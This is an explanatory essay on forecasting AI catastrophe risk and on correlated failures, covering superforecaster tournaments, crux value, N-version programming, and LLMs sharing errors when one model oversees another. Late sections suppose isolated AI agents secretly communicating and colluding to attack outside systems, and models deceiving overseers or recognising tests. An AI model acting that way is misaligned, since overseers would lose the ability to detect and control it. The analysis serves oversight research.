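The Forecasting Research Institute had already found a large disagreement about AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

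*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's overall results, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI alone, the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

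The two groups often agreed about AI developments in the near future, and when they disagreed, the differences could be modest. Both badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a follow-up from September 2025, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the AI benchmark results that occurred.

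Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so mispredicting several is closer to one large error than to several independent ones. How much that error should change a forecast of extinction depends on the probability of extinction conditional on AI progressing this fast. Someone who thinks fast progress makes alignment much harder should raise their estimate a lot, and someone who thinks even very capable AI would struggle to kill everyone should raise it less.

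### Measuring the value of a crux

The institute ran two further studies to find out which near-term events would change people's minds. Both used a measure called the value of information. Let U be the catastrophe and C a possible crux. The value of learning whether C is true is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D measures how far an estimate moves. For a move from p to q:

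D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score from switching to q if q is right. A crux has a high value if it is reasonably likely to change the forecast a lot. An alarming but almost impossible event usually has a low value.

Someone who already puts the risk at one in a million has little left to learn, so the raw value of any crux would be small. The researchers therefore divide the raw value by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen, which gives the crux's share of the maximum value.

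For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of being true. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if the crux is true and raise it to 29.7% if it is false. The crux then has about 5% of the maximum value.

A related measure, the value of discrimination, is the size of two people's disagreement now minus its expected size after they learn whether the crux is true. To calculate the expected size, the researchers need one probability for the crux, so they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

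### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists worried about AI, most of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff or others in the effective altruism community.

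For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and met for video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer study.

The median sceptic's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six gave the public and political response to AI as the reason, rather than the sceptics' arguments.

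One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

The effect is small partly because, when two people agree on how likely a crux is to be true, learning the answer can't change the expected gap between their risk estimates in percentage points, provided the more worried person would remain more worried either way. Any answer that would narrow the gap is balanced by one that would widen it. Suppose both give a crux a 20% chance of being true. The worried person's risk estimate would go from 20% to 40% if it is true and to 15% if it isn't. The sceptic's would go from 1% to 3% or 0.5%. The gap is 19 points now and would become 37 or 14.5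 points, which still averages 19 when weighted by the probability of each answer.

A crux can close much more of the gap between two people's estimates if they disagree about how likely the crux is. Suppose a worried person gives it a 50% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. The worried person's 25% estimate would become 40% if the crux is true and 10% if it is false, while the sceptic's 1% would become 10% if it is true and zero if it is false. If the crux's probability is set at 25%, the geometric mean of their odds, the expected gap would fall from 24 percentage points to 15.

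Both the worried group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically important fields. They disagreed mostly about what would happen then, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

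The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, and the median worried participant gave 40%. So some of their disagreement about 2100 is over timing, although the thousand-year question also covers less extreme outcomes.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence.

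### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better cruxes. The interviewees named events that would change their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, which the study defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They arranged the events in conditional trees, simplified Bayesian networks in which each branch shows how an event would change the risk.

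The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters made quick forecasts on them, and colleagues who knew the views of worried experts forecast on the experts' behalf. The researchers used these forecasts to choose a shorter list, which the superforecasters and 11 worried experts then assessed more carefully. The average superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, and the average expert at 17%.

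| Crux | Assessed by | Chance it happens | Average change in risk if it does | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response doesn't noticeably reduce the danger | Superforecasters | 6% | 23 times | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, housing or other basic freedoms by 2030 | Superforecasters | 16% | 13 times | 3.6% |
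| The same | Experts | 37% | 1.9 times | 1.3% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Experts | 46% | 1.5 times | 14.7% |
| AI investment is high but safety is neglected and alignment looks very difficult by 2070 | Experts | 19% | 4.2 times | 10.2% |

Individual respondents strongly influenced these averages. One superforecaster gave the loss of basic freedoms only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that answer, the average change in risk would be close to zero. No difference in value between individual questions was statistically significant.

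Still, among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, according to the superforecasters. The experts expected to learn much more from later events. For them, questions about 2050 or 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum value, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030.

When asked to assume that there was no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts raised their risk estimates, but the superforecasters lowered theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as a sign that no AGI would exist at all. The same event can therefore raise or lower a forecaster's estimate, depending on which common cause the forecaster thinks is behind it. An additional question about whether any AGI existed would separate the case with no AGI from the case with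 only unaligned AGI.

### Two cruxes at once

Knowing how each crux changes the risk by itself is not enough to work out how several would change it together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and each of two cruxes has a 20% chance of being true. Learning only that one of them is true would raise the risk to 30%, and learning only that it is false would lower the risk to 5%.

If the cruxes are always true or false together, learning that both are true gives a risk of 30%. The second crux adds nothing.

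Suppose instead that the cruxes are independent given the outcome. In worlds that end in catastrophe, each crux is true 60% of the time (30% of 20%, divided by 10%). In other worlds, it is true 15.6% of the time (70% of 20%, divided by 90%). A true crux therefore multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 60/15.6, or about 3.9. Two true cruxes multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by about 14.9, which gives odds of 1.65 to 1 and a risk of 62%.

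| How the cruxes are related | Chance both are true | Risk if both are true | Risk if neither is true | Share of maximum value from learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Independent given the outcome | 5.8% | 62% | 2.4% | 25% |

In both cases, each crux by itself has 14% of the maximum value. Asking about the cruxes separately would therefore give identical results for the two rows, and adding their values would give 27%, which is far too high for cruxes that always coincide.

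The possible range is wider than these two cases. Given only the separate answers, the risk if both cruxes are true could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%. It would be 100% if the cruxes occurred together only in worlds that end in catastrophe. For instance, a dangerous capability and a loss of human oversight might each be survivable alone but fatal together.

McCaslin and colleagues note that separate information about two conditions can't show whether their combined value is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate values. Many of the experts they interviewed had already proposed cruxes that joined two conditions with "and", such as high spending on AI together with political neglect of safety.

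The researchers therefore asked the superforecasters about four yes-or-no cruxes together: the million deaths, the loss of basic freedoms, an AI shut down after seeking power, and experts judging that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap. Seven people gave the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and the form showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied.

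On average, the group put the risk of extinction at 0.94%. The risk would be 10.7 times higher if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as high if none did. If the events involving deaths and pathogens both happened, with or without the other two, the risk would rise to 6.2%.

Multiplying the changes in risk from the earlier separate questions would give a different answer. The four averages were about 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9, which multiply to roughly 1,400. Increasing the group's earlier estimate of 0.25% by that factor would give a probability above 100%.

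Overlap between the cruxes explains only part of that difference. The averages of 23 and 13 depended heavily on a few extreme answers, and the later survey averaged the forecasts before calculating the change in risk. Two forecasters had also roughly quadrupled their estimates of the overall risk in the months between the surveys. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the combinations could explain these increases.

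### Conditional pairs and combinatorial markets

Few people will fill in 16 scenarios, and ten cruxes would require 1,024. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus use a simpler format, the conditional pair, which consists of two questions. Forecasters estimate how likely B is if A happens and how likely B is if A doesn't happen. Once it is known whether A happened, the platform cancels the question whose condition was false and scores the other.

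A conditional pair, combined with a separate forecast for A, gives the probability of every combination of A and B. In the example above, asking how likely one crux is if the other is true would show how they are related. The answer would be 100% if they always coincide and 29% if they are independent given the outcome.

Forecasts about pairs of events still can't fully describe how three events are related. Even if forecasters answered questions about every pair among the two cruxes and the catastrophe, and gave the 29%, the risk if both cruxes are true could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. To narrow that range further, forecasters would need to answer a question that assumes both cruxes are true.

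Forecasters have little incentive to work hard on conditional questions whose conditions are unlikely to be met. If a question depends on two cruxes that have a 5.8% chance of both being true, there is about a 94% chance that the platform will cancel it, so a forecaster who wants a good score would do better to study something else.

A combinatorial prediction market is designed to cover every combination of outcomes. Two cruxes and a catastrophe make eight combinations, and the market sells a ticket for each that pays $1 if that combination happens. The eight prices add up to $1. The market's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if both cruxes are true is the price of the ticket for "both cruxes true and a catastrophe" divided by the total price of the two tickets that require both cruxes to be true.

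Someone who wants to bet on an obscure combination of events may find no one to trade with. Robin Hanson designed a rule that lets an automated trader always offer a price. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q gains b × ln(q/p) if the event happens, where b sets the size of the stakes. If b is $100, a trader who raises a probability from 30% to 60% gains $69 if the event happens and loses $56 if it doesn't. The rule also lets people bet on the catastrophe given a crux without changing the market's probability for the crux.

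Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations of answers. A market can store its prices as a Bayesian network to keep the calculations manageable, but then someone has to decide which direct links between questions to leave out. No market can pay its winners after human extinction, so markets are better suited to the relations between earlier events, such as whether a serious accident would lead to a ban.

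Conditional forecasts, like the arrows in MTAIR's map, don't necessarily show a policy's effect. If governments restrict AI only after frightening accidents, catastrophe could be more likely in worlds with restrictions than in those without, even if the restrictions reduce the risk.

AI forecasters could make it much cheaper to estimate probabilities for many combinations of factors. In a February 2026 report discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028. On Metaculus, the gap has already almost closed. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

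Combining forecasts seems to help AI systems too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that 86% of the winners in an autumn 2025 contest averaged or otherwise combined several forecasts. But accurate answers to separate questions don't show that a system can estimate how the events are related.

### Slow and rapid progress

In more recent work, the institute asks directly about a common cause. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. In a survey from May and June 2026, the panel estimated several risks under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

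The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

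A catastrophe again means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Even the 10% forecast for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that the median AI expert gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed of progress. The two panels had different members, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Asking about both scenarios can help show why people disagree. Two people who accept the figures in the table but expect AI to progress at different speeds would give estimates close to 2% and 10% for 2100, and evidence about that speed would bring their estimates closer together.

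The answers also show that several harms get worse together, so a government preparing for rapid progress should expect both more cybercrime and a higher risk of catastrophe. Other common causes, such as weak computer security, probably link these harms.

The risk from AI can overlap with risks from other causes. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Some panel members thought it would be hard to imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, while others treated the remaining dangers as largely separate. An analyst who adds a 10% risk from AI to separate estimates for pandemics and nuclear war could count the same catastrophe twice if AI helps start the pandemic or the war.

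The panel also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Some members expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A smaller disaster could then lower the risk of a larger one, as in the survival-story scenario where a frightening accident makes a ban more likely. But a smaller disaster could also be a sign that safeguards are failing generally.

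We can't tell from the 62% which effect is stronger. Even a simple conditional question would be misleading, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would itself count as an event that killed at least 50 people. It would be better to ask how likely a catastrophe is in the ten years after a smaller disaster, compared with ten years without one. The superforecasters' top crux in the conditional-trees study comes closer to this, since it specifies both that AI kills a million people and that the response fails to reduce the danger.

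## Measured dependence: software faults, model errors and agent incidents

The models and surveys discussed so far rely on judgment about how their factors are related. Software engineers can measure dependence directly by running several programs on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

Their interest came from N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's answer. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, they would then fail together on only one input in a million.

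### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program was part of a hypothetical anti-missile system and decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

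Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set, so the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures were independent, the programs' separate failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

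The independence assumption was much less accurate for larger groups of programs. With independent failures, the same failure rates would produce, on average, less than one input in the million on which three or more programs failed together. There were 704 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and one of the most experienced programmers made several of them. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and thought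 none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

Programs with the same fault didn't always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Dung and Mai's table of alignment techniques lists shared weaknesses, which is closer to counting shared faults than joint failures.

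Redundancy also helped despite the dependence. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs into every possible group of three, with the majority deciding, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Reliability varied a lot between groups, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

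### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. It measures how difficult that input is. For a particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), since nothing connects their authors. Averaging this over all inputs gives:

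P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both fail under independence. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the hard and easy worlds of the first section, for example, θ is 90% or 10%, so its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.16. Two protections therefore both fail 41% of the time instead of 25%.

The variance matters most when failures are rare, because the square of a small average is close to zero. Eckhardt and Lee work through a case in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 4 inputs in 100 million. Because some inputs are harder than others, they fail together on about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as often. An engineer would need 17 programs,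 rather than the five that independence predicts, to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion.

Adding programs to a majority vote can make it less reliable if there are inputs on which more than half of all programmers' programs would fail. Adding safeguards can't reduce reliability in this way when any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that everyone finds the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption and let programmers use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes:

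P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative. Suppose method A fails on 18% of geometric problems and 2% of logical ones, method B does the reverse, and the two kinds of problem are equally common. Each method fails 10% of the time, but they fail together only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. Two programs that both used method A would fail together 1.64% of the time. Littlewood and Miller conclude that using deliberately different methods reduces joint failures and could in theory make them rarer than under independence. Separate teams don't get that benefit automatically, because someone has to choose methods that fail on different kinds of problem.

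### The common-cause formula

Analysts of nuclear safety often use a cruder model, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of n components fails with a small probability p, then:

P(all n fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ

Suppose each safeguard fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared:

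| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% |

The last row describes ten techniques like those in Dung and Mai's example. Adding safeguards after the third hardly lowers the risk, because the shared cause alone defeats all of them 1% of the time. Halving the shared fraction would halve the risk, so it is better to look for the shared cause than to build an eleventh safeguard.

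The formula is too pessimistic when a shared cause defeats only some of the components, as Knight and Leveson's data show. About a fifth of the failures in their experiment happened on inputs where at least one other program failed too. With β set to a fifth, the formula predicts that all 27 programs would fail together on about 140 inputs, but no input defeated more than eight. Engineers have more detailed versions that allow for partial failures, but these need more data. The nuclear industry can estimate such fractions from decades of records of pumps, valves and generators that failed together, but nobody has comparable records for AI safeguards.

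### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. Forty years later, AI has made the experiment cheap to repeat.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

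Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues traced some of the other faults to ambiguity in the specification.

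The ratio of observed to expected joint failures depends heavily on which programs are included. It is 3.7 for all 48 programs but 155 for the 13 written in Pascal, even though the number of joint failures is almost the same (429 and 419). Adding programs raises the number expected by chance, but it adds few new inputs on which programs tend to fail together. A ratio measured in one group therefore can't simply be applied to another.

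When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. They call this strong evidence that N-version programming is useful with coding agents. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been 173. Most of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting one bad program. The groups that still failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the circle mistake.

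*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with more varied tasks, in which 12 language models attempted 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On an average problem, 66% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. For inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted number, the figure was 72%.

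Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages, and changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

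Groups of five programs from a single model solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups, even though voting helped the mixed groups more. This may be because the strongest models produced more of the programs that passed the basic tests. An overseer choosing between a second copy of an excellent model and a weaker but different one faces the same trade-off between quality and diversity.

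### The same wrong answers

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answer when they make mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions to check whether two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
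|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly known link between them.

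The random baseline probably makes the models look more alike than their training alone would explain. Question writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and people would often choose the same ones. Some questions may also have a mistake in the answer key, in which case accurate models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also accounts for how confident the models are in each answer. It is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and one when they agree completely. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty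 doesn't seem to explain the trend.

For programs, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed less like other models than weaker ones did, although several programs from the same strong model still failed together. The results may conflict partly because Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed on the same tests, whereas Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong. Two models might rarely fail together but always give the same wrong answer when they do. Writing a program is also a very different task from choosing among listed answers. The models in the two multiple-choice studies are now well behind the best available, so it remains open whether today's strongest models fail more alike.

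Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to show the effect of correlated judgments. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Even perfect judges would presumably have agreed to reject some of those applicants, so the models' shared errors explain only part of the difference.

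### When one model checks another

An AI overseer is useful only if it catches the mistakes that the system it oversees makes. To test this, Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers, using its own answers as the key. It gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

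*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this problem in software security, the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = (share of tasks where a flaw gets past both models) ÷ (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate)

Researchers measure the checker's miss rate on flaws they plant independently of the builder. Suppose the builder introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of the planted flaws. If the two fail independently, the builder should introduce a flaw that the checker misses in 2% of tasks. If the actual figure is 6%, the ratio of actual to expected is 3, and the checker is missing 60% of the builder's flaws. A ratio below 1 would mean that the checker catches this builder's flaws more reliably than the planted ones, which is the better-than-independent case that Littlewood and Miller described.

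The ratio describes a particular builder and checker, so a checker that works well with one builder may work badly with another. The same applies to a human reviewer, who can lose independence by reading the AI's verdict before forming an opinion. A high ratio doesn't prove that training gave the two models a shared blind spot, because the planted flaws may have been easier to find. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured whether models that build, defend and test the same software all fail together.

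Dependence also matters more for some tasks than for others. In Li's security pipeline, the correlation between the two stages' errors ranged from about zero to 0.78, depending on the model and the data. As in the first section's examples, positive dependence lowers the risk for a chain of stages but would raise it for a set of backups. Li also found that measuring joint failures helps only with enough data. A large audit improved on the usual limit, the sum of the stages' error rates, by 13.7%, while an audit that was too small gave a worse limit than the sum.

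Rare joint failures are even harder to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. Showing with 95% confidence that ten safeguards fail together less than once in ten billion cases would take about 30 billion tests with no joint failure.

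### Agents that can communicate

In all these experiments, the programs and models had no contact with one another. Eckhardt and Lee's formula depends on this, because it assumes that failures are conditionally independent given the input.

AI agents can break that condition by communicating. Suppose a thousand agents are meant to be isolated from one another, and individual tests show that each has a 1% chance of attacking an outside system. If they act independently, we would expect about ten to attack, and it would be practically impossible for hundreds to attack together. But an agent that found a way to send messages might persuade the others to join in, and individual tests can't show how likely that is.

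If hundreds of agents attacked together, an investigator would have to work out whether they had colluded or had behaved alike because they were similar and had the same task. Isolation is itself a safeguard that can fail, and a single breach could remove the independence of every agent that isolation had kept apart.

### How far the measurements carry over

These results apply most directly to plans that use AI to oversee or train other AI. Goel and colleagues found, for example, that weak-to-strong generalisation improved the stronger model more when it and its weaker supervisor made different mistakes. But deceiving an overseer is not a mistake in the way that a wrong answer is, so the rate at which two models share mistakes doesn't show whether they would hide the same thing.

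Researchers could apply several alignment techniques to the same models and count how often the techniques fail together. That would improve on a table of opinions, but the failures that matter most would happen in systems more capable than any researchers could test, and such systems might also recognise the tests.

The measurements are of very little help in estimating whether progress in AI will stall or governments will agree on a ban, because nobody can repeat either a million times. Eckhardt and Lee's formula still applies if the "inputs" are the different ways the world might be, but its variance then describes someone's uncertainty about the world, and no experiment supplies that number. The protections can also affect each other, unlike the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where one program's failure couldn't change how another worked. For example, a failed ban could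 speed up a race between developers or cut funding for alignment research.

The size of the correction also depends on how reliable the protections are. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared by all of them, the chance that all ten fail is 100 million times higher than if they failed independently. For Cappelen and colleagues' moderate optimist, who gives each survival story a 50% chance, the same share would raise the risk only from 6.25% to 9.8%. (This figure uses the exact calculation because the simple formula is accurate only for low failure rates.) The one-tenth share is an assumption in both cases, and the survival stories have no record of past failures from which to estimate it.
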